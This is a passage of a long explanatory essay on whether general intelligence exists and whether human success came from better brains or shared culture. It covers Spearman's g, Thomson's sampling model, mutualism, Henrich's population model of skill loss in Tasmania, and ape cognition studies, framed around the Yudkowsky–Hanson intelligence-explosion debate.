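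The economist Bryan Caplan objected on Econlib (2013) that adults with high IQs don't get smarter over time, even when they devote their lives to studying intelligence, and that self-reinforcing processes eventually level off. A commenter replied that clever people have no good way to change how their brains work, whereas a program with access to its own code would. He or she also thought the levelling off could come far above human intelligence. Caplan's observation is good evidence that a general ability doesn't give its owner a way to raise it, but the ability could still exist and could be easier to raise in a machine.

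### A word like "strength"

In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people can fear an intelligence explosion without believing in a mysterious essence of intelligence, contrary to what some sceptics think. He says intelligence only has to exist in the ordinary, fuzzy way that strength does, and he describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. Calling Mike Tyson stronger than Alexander's grandmother means that he would beat her at boxing, wrestling, lifting weights and many other contests. People use one word for all this because the results nearly always go together.

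The word "strong" works less well for comparing Tyson with Arnold Schwarzenegger, since one might box better and the other lift more. And if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength or with winning fights, people would have good reason to stop using the word.

Alexander thinks "intelligence" passes the same test. He says that verbal and maths scores on the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, while grip strength in the right and left hands correlates at 0.76. Squaring these correlations shows that one score predicts about 52% of the variation in the other for the SAT, and about 58% for grip strength. He also mentions that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, scored 135 on an IQ test. That may seem low for the best chess player in the world, but it puts a man selected purely for chess in the top 1%.

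All this supports the statistical claim but not yet the causal one. The pupils at the imaginary sports day would also have found "fitness" a useful word, even though their fitness came from ten unconnected parts of the body.

Alexander suggests that mental abilities go together because some factors affect many of them at once, as testosterone affects all the muscles. His examples include schooling, childhood exposure to lead, and dementia. He also includes brain size, which correlates with intelligence at about 0.2, and the insulation around nerve fibres, which seems to matter too.

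This is a weaker causal claim than Spearman's, since it involves several broad causes, none of which explains everything. By Alexander's figure, brain size predicts only 4% of the variation in intelligence between people. The weaker claim may still be enough for Yudkowsky's argument. Steroids make people stronger at nearly everything, even though strength doesn't consist of steroids. Similarly, an engineer who wants a more intelligent machine doesn't have to find the one cause of intelligence, as long as some broad cause can be increased much further.

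Alexander also uses steroids to explain an intelligence explosion. In his example, a box of steroids has a very tight lid, and anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger. He says this shows only that the idea is coherent. An explosion would require a long row of boxes with tighter and tighter lids, and each dose would have to be large enough to open the next box.

Hanson could accept almost all of this, since he also treats intelligence as an average over many tasks, but he would have to show that the broad causes are either weak or available to everybody. Alexander would have to show that at least one of these causes keeps working far beyond the human range. Differences between people can't settle that, because nobody has a brain ten times the normal size, so he looks for evidence in AI systems, which have improved at many tasks together as companies gave them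 more computing power and data.

### Problems nobody has met before

Another argument for a general ability starts from the number of situations people can face. Forty yes-or-no facts about a situation, such as whether it is raining and whether the shop is open, allow more than a trillion combinations. Someone who met a new combination every second for eighty years would see about 2.5 billion, fewer than one in four hundred. Yet a hotel manager who has never had a burst pipe, a film crew and a wedding on the same morning will usually cope. On this argument, people must have some general way of solving problems, because memorised rules could never cover so many situations.

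A single rule can cover many situations, though. "If it's raining, take a coat" depends on only one of the forty facts, so it applies to half of the trillion situations. But good rules are hard to find. There are 9,880 ways to choose three facts out of forty and more than 90,000 ways to choose four, and someone who tried combinations at random would waste years on useless rules, such as ones that combine rain with shop hours. This is the strongest part of the argument, because something must be steering people towards the rules worth trying.

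Researchers know of general methods for finding rules of thumb. One is to drop some of a problem's constraints, solve the easier problem and use the answer as a guide. A walker in a strange city can ignore the buildings, work out the straight-line direction to her hotel, and first try the streets that lead roughly that way. A removal firm can ignore the shapes of the furniture and add up its volume to find the fewest vans it could need. So at least some tools are general. Hanson could agree and still say, as he does about knowledge in general, that the most general tools supply relatively little of the value.

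A defender of the cultural account can also answer that people rarely have to find the rules themselves. A child's parents tell her that rain matters when choosing a coat and that shop hours don't. Evolution may also have given her built-in hints about what to notice. When Yudkowsky offered human babies as an example of a good architecture fed with raw data, Hanson replied that babies' genes contain a great deal of content about what to pay attention to, and that adults teach babies explicitly.

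This moves the problem from one person to a whole society. About 100 billion people have ever lived. Even if each of them had met different situations and passed on everything they learned, together they would have had only about 100 billion times as much experience as one person. Describing a situation with thirty-seven more yes-or-no facts multiplies the number of possibilities by more than that. So societies can't have got their knowledge just by trying things at random and copying whatever worked. They must have searched more efficiently.

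They could have done so without very clever individuals. Imagine a lock with forty on/off switches that opens only when every switch is in the right position. A thief has more than a trillion combinations to try. But if each switch clicks when it is right, he needs forty flips at most. Many practical problems resemble the clicking lock. A canoe with a slightly better hull is slightly faster, and other builders can copy it without knowing why. Over many generations, builders may end up with an excellent canoe that none of them could have designed. A mathematical proof is often more like the lock without clicks, because a chain of reasoning with a gap may prove nothing until somebody sees how to close it.

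Yudkowsky doubts that more people can make up for weaker brains. He says that twice as many scientists produce twice as many papers but not twice as much science, and that a billion squirrel brains couldn't compete with one human brain. Hanson answers that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements. Both can be right, because squirrels may lack the ability that makes sharing worthwhile, and a brilliant loner who has that ability still has nobody to share with.

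*A Case for the Least Forgiving Take on Alignment* argues that if general intelligence didn't exist, animals would differ much more in their mental abilities, and people would be worse at applying what they know to new cases. Octopuses would often get what they wanted in ways no human could understand.

The last prediction is clever, because a mind made of one set of special tools might well fail to understand a mind made of another. But culture could also explain why biologists understand octopuses, since they learn partly by watching the animals for years and reading what earlier biologists wrote. Octopuses and people also deal with the same physical world, so many of the same tools are useful to both.

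Better evidence for a general ability would come from people who solve problems where their culture offers no method and a partly right answer gives no sign of being close. Hanson's side could respond to any such case by naming the familiar tools people combined. But it would also have to explain how those people knew which tools to pick, without appealing to the general ability it denies.

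## Did humans overtake other apes through better brains or shared culture?

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. Since then humans have settled almost every part of the planet, while chimpanzees still live in what remains of their forests. No other species has pulled so far ahead of its relatives, so both sides of the debate cite this as evidence. Yudkowsky credits changes to the brain that made individuals far better thinkers, while Henrich credits culture.

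### What a bigger brain can explain

A chimpanzee's brain is about 400 cubic centimetres, according to Arizona State University's *Brains over Brawn*. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) puts the human brain at about 1,250, or three times as much, though elsewhere it gives the ratio as four. Body size doesn't explain the difference. Discover Magazine's *Why don’t apes have bigger brains?* reports that a human brain is seven times as big as the brains of other animals of similar size, while a chimpanzee's is only twice as big as expected.

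The extra tissue seems to be organised as it is in other primates. Neuron counts by the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, described in the magazine Sapiens, suggest that a rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be about forty times as heavy, but a primate brain only about thirteen times. She attributes the human brain's success partly to a small change in brain organisation more than 60 million years ago, which humans share with other primates.

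Yudkowsky thinks the difference between human brains and those of other apes lies mostly in how they work, rather than in their size. He argues that natural selection can enlarge an organ quickly. If *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had needed only a brain four times as big, the change would probably have taken much less time than it did.

Yudkowsky infers from the brain's growth over human evolution that better ways of thinking made extra brain tissue more valuable. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets it do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, natural selection should shrink the brain and direct the saved energy elsewhere, such as to the immune system. Instead, the brain grew. Yudkowsky also sees no sign that each further improvement took evolution much longer than the last.

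This is a good argument that bigger brains were an advantage, but it doesn't show what they were used for. In *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human*, Henrich (2023) argues that culture drove brain growth over the past two million years, because people needed room to store and organise what others taught them. Culture may also have helped supply the energy for bigger brains. According to Discover Magazine, other apes have small brains because they can't eat enough to feed larger ones. Cooking gets more energy out of the same food, and people learn to cook from one another.

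The front of the brain, which people often link to planning, is another possible explanation. Yudkowsky says humans have six times as much prefrontal cortex as chimpanzees. But Scientific American's *Gorillas Agree* reports a comparison of species in which human frontal lobes were not unusually large relative to the rest of the brain. This rules out a disproportionate enlargement, but humans may still benefit from the additional frontal tissue that comes with a bigger brain.

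### Falling up the stairs

Yudkowsky's *Surprised by Brains* (2008) is a dialogue in which two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about the first humans. The Sceptic argues that chimpanzees share 95% of the human genome, so they should be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer can't say exactly why this is wrong, but suggests that learning may compound during childhood, or that one missing part may make as much difference as the one that separates walking from flying. Yudkowsky meant the dialogue to show how surprising intelligence would have seemed in advance, and didn't claim that the analogy proved anything about AI.

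In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky offered a guess about how humans pulled ahead. An ape that gets better at predicting other apes may also get better at understanding itself, which may help it develop language. Language makes politics possible, and politics rewards apes that can outwit their rivals. Each step makes the next more likely, so in Yudkowsky's phrase "we fell up the stairs". He also compared this process to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction died away when each splitting atom caused slightly fewer than one further split on average, but doubled every two minutes when that average reached 1.0006.

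Nearly every step in Yudkowsky's account of how the human brain improved involves other people. An ape alone on an island would gain little from language and nothing from politics. The account is therefore partly about social life, and the reactor analogy fits a culture that starts to accumulate just as well as it fits a brain that starts to improve.

Humans overtaking other apes is also only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on a forum about AI and rationality, looks for others and considers how chimpanzees fare against lions and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent, but they don't control leopards, which sometimes prey on them. Greater intelligence evidently doesn't bring control by itself, at least at that level.

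### Explorers who couldn't feed themselves

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led a party of 27 Americans into the forests of Darien in Panama, ignoring advice from the Cuna people who lived there. The men were experienced frontiersmen, but they soon ran short of food. According to Henrich, their fishhook broke and they failed to make the hooks, spears and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Most survived on palm nuts, whose acid damaged their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team, using Cuna canoes and guides, found the rest.

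Henrich has collected other such cases. Robert Burke and William Wills died in the Australian interior in 1861, although Aboriginal people lived there. John Franklin's men died in the Canadian Arctic, where Inuit families raised children. These explorers had normal human brains, language and a strong motive to think hard, but they lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over many generations.

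Much of this knowledge works even when nobody understands it. Traditional cooks in the Americas add wood ash to maize, which releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. When researchers asked why, the cooks said it was their custom and wasn't necessary. Because the cooks don't know that the ash does anything, it is hard to credit the recipe to anyone's reasoning.

The explorers' failures are stronger evidence about knowledge than about brains. Strain's men were hungry and spent only a few months in Darien, where the Cuna had lived for centuries. Henrich adds that humans would also lose a survival contest there to monkeys from somewhere else. He is probably right, but the contest would test digestion as well as intelligence. Monkeys can live on raw food that human stomachs handle badly, and Henrich himself thinks cooking made human stomachs smaller.

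Castaways who survived don't settle the matter either. Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor who probably inspired *Robinson Crusoe*, lived alone on a Pacific island for more than four years, but he had a gun, tools and goats left by earlier sailors. We also can't tell from any of these stories whether another species could have accumulated the knowledge. A chimpanzee that grew up among the Cuna would not have built a canoe, even with canoe-builders all around it.

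### Toddlers against apes

In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared the species more directly by giving the same tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-and-a-half-year-old children. The physical tests covered space, quantities, and cause and effect. The social tests included copying someone's solution to a problem and working out what a person was trying to do. If human brains are better at everything, the children should have outperformed the apes on both kinds of test.

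*Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that, in a study by Herrmann and her colleagues, children did about as well on physical tests as chimpanzees with an average age of ten. On the social tests, the children did far better than both the chimpanzees and the orangutans. Herrmann and her colleagues took this as evidence that humans have special skills for learning from others, rather than simply more general intelligence.

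Later researchers gave similar tests to other animals. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they scored much as the apes had. Ravens, whose brains are many times smaller, also did about as well as great apes. Either brain size matters surprisingly little, or these tests are too coarse to detect important differences.

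For that reason the tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weak evidence. The children were also still early in their development. Older children would beat any chimpanzee at physical problems, but they would have learned a great deal from adults and perhaps from school, so the test would no longer separate the effects of brains and culture. The social result is stronger evidence, though the experimenters were human, which may have made them easier for children to read.

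The children's advantage may have begun with their bodies. Moore (2025), in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, discusses Kliesch's hypothesis that the physical helplessness of human babies helped make humans into learners who look to others first. A young chimpanzee can soon climb off its mother and explore, whereas a human baby can't move around by itself and spends months watching the adults who carry it. The hypothesis is attractive because it doesn't require a sudden leap in general intelligence, but the baby still needs a brain that can make use of what it sees.

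The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that the key difference between humans and other apes is "shared intentionality", the ability and wish to pursue goals together and share states of mind. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* points out that the benefits of cooperation today can't explain why this ability evolved in humans and not in chimpanzees, since natural selection doesn't plan ahead. The same question applies to the first step of Yudkowsky's cascade.

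### How many people does a skill need?

If people get most of their competence from one another, the number of people should matter. Henrich (2004) worked out how in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*. Suppose N learners differ in their skill at making fishing nets, and in each generation everyone tries to copy the best net-maker. Most end up worse than her, because they miss details or guess wrongly, but a few do better through luck or experiment.

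Two numbers describe how the copying goes. The copying loss, α, is how far the most likely result falls below the skill of the person copied. The spread of guesses, β, is larger when learners' results differ more. The average skill of the group then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N, which grows by about 0.69 every time N doubles. The 0.577 comes from the bell-like curve, with a long tail of lucky results, that Henrich assumes for the learners. Because of that tail, the average learner does slightly better than the most likely result.

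Suppose α is 5 points and β is 1 point. The average learner ends up 5 − 0.577, or about 4.42, points below the best net-maker. But the best of N people is typically ln N points above the group's average, which is also about 4.42 for 83 people, so a group of about that size can just keep the skill. Over time, nets get better in a bigger group and worse in a smaller one. If α is 7 points, the group needs about 616 learners to keep the skill.

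In general, the number needed is e raised to the power (α/β − 0.577), where e is about 2.718. The table shows this number for skills of increasing difficulty, and how much each skill changes, in units of β, in groups of two sizes.

| Difficulty (α/β) | Learners needed to keep the skill | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 6 | 227 | +2.9 | +1.5 |
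| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

One consequence is that disagreement among learners helps the group. When people make very different guesses, most of the unusual ones fail, but the group needs only one good guess because everyone then copies it. Another consequence is that a shrinking population can lose hard skills while it keeps improving easy ones.

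The formula assumes that everyone can find the best net-maker and copy her. Many people learn from their parents instead, though studies of small societies disagree about how many. Some find 70 or 80% for crafts, and others find near 5%. Henrich added learning from parents to his model and found that it slows the change but leaves the required number of learners the same. This follows only if children copy their parents without losing any skill. If half the learners copy a parent and lose just as much as the others, the group needs about 7,000 learners instead of 83, assuming the spread of skill stays the same.

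### What happened in Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tool. People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, when they could still walk there from Australia, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal people across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

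The Tasmanians had once made some of the things they lacked. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared from the archaeological record. The Tasmanians probably stopped making warm clothing too, since they seem to have used some of the bone tools to make it. Over the same period, their stone tools got slightly better.

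Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of contact. He leaves out children and allows for a division of labour between men and women, which gives about 1,000 learners for a skill, or 800 without the elderly. If isolation cut the number of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, the group would lose skills with a difficulty of 8 and keep those with a difficulty of 7, as in the table. A lost skill might also be hard to recover. One clever person could reinvent the barbed spear, but later learners would slowly lose the skill again.

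Some archaeologists think instead that the Tasmanians gave up things they no longer needed, and one has suggested that grease and ochre protected the skin better than clothes did. In reply, Henrich points to the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the cold southern tip of South America. They too lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they wore sewn capes and moccasins, fished with nets, and made bone-tipped arrows in a 14-step process. A small population might also lose tools by chance. Henrich answers that chance losses would have included simple tools as well as complex ones, and that useful tools would have reappeared.

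The comparison with Tierra del Fuego is good evidence that a cold coast doesn't make nets useless, but it supports the model less clearly. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians, but doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β in each generation, so their contact with larger groups to the north would have to explain most of the difference. Henrich also mentions the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, who had little contact with the mainland and whose tools for getting food were about as simple as the Tasmanians'.

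The loss of fishing is the most disputed. Fish bones vanish from the Tasmanian archaeological record about 3,800 years ago, and later Tasmanians refused fish in disgust when Europeans offered it. But the bones might have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. Henrich says his argument would still hold, because never starting to fish on a rich coast is just as puzzling as stopping.

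Nobody has measured α and β for any of these skills. Henrich hoped archaeologists would measure them experimentally, because without measurements anyone can decide after the fact that the lost skills were hard and the surviving ones easy. The model shows how a fall in population could have caused the losses, but it doesn't establish that it did.

In 2016 the philosopher Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued that Henrich's model and a similar one link population size to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with what archaeologists and anthropologists have found. They concluded that changes in the complexity of ancient tools need some other explanation. Henrich and other researchers replied that their critics had ignored evidence linking population size to the complexity of languages and to rates of innovation.

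Henrich later cited evidence that bigger and denser populations tend to produce more patents, and that people in laboratory experiments tend to end up with better products when they can learn from more partners. The experiments show that the mechanism can work over a few hours, on tasks the researchers chose. The patent evidence is harder to interpret because inventive people often move to big cities, which may explain some of those cities' patents.

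Population alone can't explain the history of human technology. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, describe a loop in which more people produce more inventions, and those inventions support more people. They think it roughly fits the past 11,000 years or so, but they find the period before that puzzling. Humans had large brains for a very long time before their tools began to change quickly, which is also hard to explain by brains alone.

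### Copying and understanding

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks that accounts like Henrich's leave out the role of reasoning. He says humans live in a "cognitive niche", a term he took from the anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Other animals evolve defences against a predator's claws over thousands of generations, but they can't evolve fast enough to counter a hunter who works out a new trap in an afternoon. Pinker argues that causal reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more useful, since a good idea is more useful to someone who can trade it for another.

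The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues argue that technical reasoning, the ability to work out how objects act on one another, matters for copying as well as for invention. Somebody who watches a toolmaker has to know which movements shape the stone and which are irrelevant, such as scratching an itch. A learner who understands the tool can also leave out a step that different materials make unnecessary.

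Maxime Derex and colleagues tested how well people need to understand a device to improve it. One person after another adjusted the weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each could see what the previous person had done. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the later participants understood them no better than the earlier ones. As with the clicking lock, people could see straight away whether a change had helped, so the result is only weak evidence about inventions that don't work at all until every part is in place.

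Henrich accepts that humans may have evolved special abilities for thinking about tools, but he thinks culture produced them. Other animals use tools too and would presumably benefit from understanding them better, yet they haven't evolved this ability to the same degree. Children also tend to look for causes more when a person shows them a tool than when the same events happen without a person. On great inventors, he points out that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as with calculus and the telephone, because the ideas they need are already circulating. That is fair, but Newton and Leibniz were unusually able, and thousands of other people had access to the same ideas and didn't invent calculus.

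### Does one ability vary across species?

In 2011, Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland tested whether primate species that are good at copying are also good at solving problems alone, which might not be the case if these abilities had evolved separately. They counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use, deception and extracting hidden food in 62 species, adjusting for how much scientists had studied each one. Species with high counts for one behavior tended to have high counts for the others, and a single factor summarized much of the difference between species. Species that scored higher on this factor also tended to have bigger brains and to learn better in laboratories.

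This is the positive manifold again, but across species instead of people. It counts against the view that copying is unrelated to other abilities. But it has the same weakness as evidence for a single cause, because a bigger brain might simply have more room for every special skill. In a 2017 review of animal studies, Judith Burkart and colleagues found results consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that a common factor doesn't prove a general ability exists, and called for further tests.

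Closely related species sometimes seem to specialise in different cognitive skills. *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees* (Herrmann, Hare and colleagues, 2010) found that bonobos were better at tasks about other minds, while chimpanzees were better at tasks about tools and physical causes. This matches how they live, since chimpanzees depend more on tools to get food. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition*, a review of work on many species, argues that there is no "one cognition" by which species can be ranked.

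*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) reports a different result from a comparison of the sociable Sumatran species with the more solitary Bornean one. The researchers tested zoo animals so that both groups had lived in similar conditions. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems, and more cautious and patient. The researchers had predicted this because, in a sociable species, natural selection favours animals that learn well from others. If learning alone uses the same abilities, such as attention, memory and self-control, it should improve as well.

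One pair of species can't establish the rule, because Sumatran and Bornean orangutans differ in more than their social lives. But if the prediction is right, the explanations based on brains and culture partly overlap, because culture would have improved individual brains, making people better at thinking even about things nobody had taught them.

### Is learning from others a general ability?

Learning from others seems to qualify as a general ability, since no other single skill covers so much. A child who can learn from people can pick up cooking, grammar and how to mend a net, even if all of these are new to her.

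Henrich would describe the human ability to learn from others as a collection of skills. People seem especially ready to learn about food, dangerous animals and gossip. They also use separate cues, such as age, success and prestige, to choose whom to copy, and they check whether teachers act on what they say. Together, these specialised skills could still help with almost any task.

The more important limit is that people can copy a solution only if someone already has one. A child can learn an unfamiliar task by watching an aunt who knows it, but if the task is new to everyone, watching others can perhaps supply only parts of an answer. Henrich cites a proposal that culture also improved abstract thinking, by giving each person many lifetimes' worth of examples to generalise from. If that is right, people acquired a general ability to reason because they had so much material from others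 to practise on.

Even a small improvement in copying could have had enormous effects, so the size of the result doesn't show that the change in the brain was big. By Henrich's formula, a group of 300 apes will lose a skill with a difficulty of 7. If slightly better attention reduces the difficulty to 6, the same group will keep the skill and improve it. Hanson relies on this kind of threshold in "Debating Yudkowsky" (2011), where he suggests that language made human culture more precise and free hands made it more useful.

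Yudkowsky treats chimpanzees' inability to do science as evidence of a deeper difference between their brains and ours. Hanson answers that many humans can't work as scientists either, although they have the same kind of brain as those who can. He adds that chimpanzees don't do simple human jobs mainly because most animals refuse to take orders. This second claim is hard to believe, because even a willing chimpanzee couldn't follow a recipe. Yudkowsky thinks that even if chimpanzees could pass skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years.

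Yudkowsky still takes the threshold seriously because it threatens his own argument. If humans gained most of their advantage by starting to accumulate knowledge, this may have been a one-time gain that a smarter mind could not repeat. He answers that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. People still need years to teach what they know, whereas machines might copy a complete skill in moments. In Henrich's formula, however, perfect copying makes both α and β zero, so skills would neither decay nor improve unless someone in the group could come up with something new.

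## Why do people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others?

Researchers have few species to compare, but millions of people have taken mental tests. Hanson claims that many separate modules could produce the common factor in their scores, and this can be checked partly with arithmetic.

### From school marks to *g*

Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, compared English schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with one another and with their results on simple tests of the senses. At one preparatory school, boys' places in classics correlated 0.83 with their places in French and 0.63 with their places in music. Even the ability to tell musical notes apart correlated 0.45 with maths. Spearman concluded that one general ability contributed to all of these. Science News' *Essence of g* reports that he found this ability hard to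 define but thought it drew on a kind of "mental energy".

On his theory, two tests correlate only because both depend on the general ability. Their correlation should therefore equal the product of their factor loadings, which measure how strongly scores on each test correlate with that ability. Anyone who knows the correlations between tests can calculate the loadings.

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with number puzzles and 0.48 with memory, and number puzzles correlate 0.42 with memory. Multiply the two correlations that involve vocabulary and divide by the third. The loadings for number puzzles and memory cancel out, which leaves the vocabulary loading squared:

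0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64

The vocabulary loading is the square root of 0.64, or 0.8. Number puzzles must then have a loading of 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7, and memory a loading of 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the common factor accounts for. Here the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. Real tests give similar results. Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) say in *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process* that *g* often accounts for about half of the variation in a set of tests.

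Three tests can't show whether Spearman was right, because almost any three positive correlations will yield three loadings. Four tests can. If one ability explains every correlation, then splitting four subjects into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations should give the same answer however you split them, since each answer multiplies the same four loadings. Spearman's marks in classics, French, English and music pass this test well:

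- classics with French, and English with music: 0.83 × 0.51 = 0.42
- classics with English, and French with music: 0.78 × 0.57 = 0.44
- classics with music, and French with English: 0.63 × 0.67 = 0.42

### Separate abilities, and a factor above them

A single factor, *g*, fits the results of larger sets of tests less well. Two vocabulary tests correlate more closely with each other than their loadings on *g* would predict, and so do two tests of mental rotation. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone gave more than fifty tests to 240 students and explained the results with about seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension, number, spatial thinking and memory.

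Thurstone could do without *g* because different sets of factors can account for the same correlations. Factors are like the axes on a map. You can describe where a house stands by its distance north and east, or by its distance along the river and back from the bank, and both descriptions are accurate. Changing from one set of factors to another in this way is called rotation. Spearman's axis ran through the middle of all the tests, while Thurstone turned his axes so that each ran close to one cluster of similar tests.

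But the separate abilities Thurstone proposed correlated with one another, so a statistician could compute a common factor from them too. Thurstone eventually accepted that there might be a general factor above them.

Many psychologists now use a layered model that grew out of this compromise and is named after Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a list of digits. The middle layer contains about ten broad ones, including reasoning about unfamiliar problems, acquired knowledge and speed. The top layer is *g*. The three men disagreed about this layer, as Horn didn't believe in *g*.

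After reanalysing more than 460 sets of test scores, Carroll believed in a general factor, *g*, but warned against exaggerating its importance. Carroll (1994) estimated that *g* contributes, on average, only a little more than half of what a test has in common with other tests, and that narrower factors can matter almost as much. A person's *g* is therefore a fairly good guide to how they will do on many tests, but a poor guide to which ones they will do best on.

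### Ten thousand small skills

Godfrey Thomson realised as early as 1914 that the correlations Spearman found between mental tests didn't require a general ability, according to *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009). In 1916 he made up test scores from dice throws, with no general ability in them, and they showed the same pattern. He did not object to mental testing, and his research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in one year, according to Ian Deary's lecture *An intelligent Scotland*.

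Thomson's model works like the imaginary sports day, with a very large number of small, independent skills in place of the ten bodily parts. Each test draws on a random share of these skills, and a person's score is the sum of the skills that test uses.

Suppose there are 10,000 small skills. Vocabulary uses 64% of them, or 6,400, and number puzzles use 49%, or 4,900. Since each test samples the skills at random, 64% of the skills used in number puzzles also help with vocabulary, so the two tests share 3,136. The correlation is the number of shared skills divided by the square root of 6,400 × 4,900, or 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56, the same as before.

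In general, if two tests use shares p₁ and p₂ of the skills, they share a fraction p₁p₂, and their correlation is

p₁p₂ / √(p₁p₂) = √(p₁p₂)

If memory uses 36% of the skills, all three correlations match those from Spearman's model.

| Tests | Skills they share | Correlation in Thomson's model | Product of loadings in Spearman's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and number puzzles | 3,136 | 3,136 / 5,600 = 0.56 | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 |
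| Vocabulary and memory | 2,304 | 2,304 / 4,800 = 0.48 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Number puzzles and memory | 1,764 | 1,764 / 4,200 = 0.42 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |

A fourth test wouldn't distinguish the two models. In Thomson's model, each test's loading is the square root of the share of skills it uses, so the products of pairs of correlations come out equal there too. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, conclude that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but offer radically different accounts of how the brain works. So Hanson is right that a common factor doesn't require a common ability.

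Tredoux (2025) objects that Thomson's model only restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point, and that Thomson himself disavowed it as a description of how the mind physically works. This is a reason not to take the 10,000 skills literally, but the model can still show that Spearman's inference was too quick without accurately describing the brain.

In *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi suggests a possible way to tell the models apart, though it does not work for Spearman's full model. Suppose you could remove chance from everyone's scores, perhaps by testing them many times, and plot each person as a point with one axis per test. If a single ability determined all the scores, the points would lie on a line, whereas in Thomson's model they could lie anywhere. But Spearman also gave each test a specific ability of its own, and those would scatter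 people away from the line too.

A more serious problem for Thomson's model is that with very many independent skills, the differences between people would mostly average out. If each person has an even chance of having each of 10,000 skills, the average person has 5,000, and about two people in three have between 4,950 and 5,050. Even the most gifted person in a million would have only about 5% more skills than average. Yet some adults can repeat nine digits after hearing them once, and others only five.

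Either small differences in the number of skills have large effects, or there are far fewer independent skills, or the skills vary together. The correlations in the table don't depend on the number of skills, so Thomson's explanation could work with only a hundred. Hanson can't assume a small number as easily, because he thinks broad ability probably takes thousands of modules. If those modules varied together, something broad would have to cause it, such as the brain-chemistry resource he suggested.

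### Abilities that help one another grow

Spearman and Thomson both explain the correlations by something that test scores have in common from the start. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), showed that abilities could start out unrelated and become correlated as children develop. They called this process mutualism, after the biological term for species that benefit each other.

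A good vocabulary helps a child understand more of what a maths teacher says, and good reasoning helps the child work out what a new word means from the rest of the sentence. In the model, each ability grows towards a limit, and the other abilities raise that limit.

For example, suppose each of two abilities ends up at its own independent limit plus a quarter of the other's final level. A child whose limits are 15 for vocabulary and 15 for reasoning will reach 20 on both, because 15 plus a quarter of 20 is 20. Another child with the same limit for reasoning but a limit of 30 for vocabulary will reach 36 for vocabulary and 24 for reasoning. Her reasoning is better than the first child's only because her vocabulary helped it grow.

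If the limits vary independently and equally among children, the final abilities will correlate at 0.47. This correlation arises without a general ability or any overlap between the tests.

Mutualism, unlike a fixed general ability, predicts that being better at one skill helps people improve at others. Psychologists tested this in people aged 14 to 25, 566 of whom took vocabulary and reasoning tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who started with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and vice versa. Mutualism fitted the results better than a general factor did. This is good evidence that abilities affect each other's growth, though something the researchers didn't measure, such as a demanding school, could have influenced both.

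According to the simplest version of mutualism, abilities become correlated by helping one another grow, so *g* should be weak in small children and stronger in adults. In 2014 the psychologist Gilles Gignac reported that it was about equally strong from early childhood to old age. This is evidence against the simplest version, unless most of the mutual help comes before children are old enough to take the tests.

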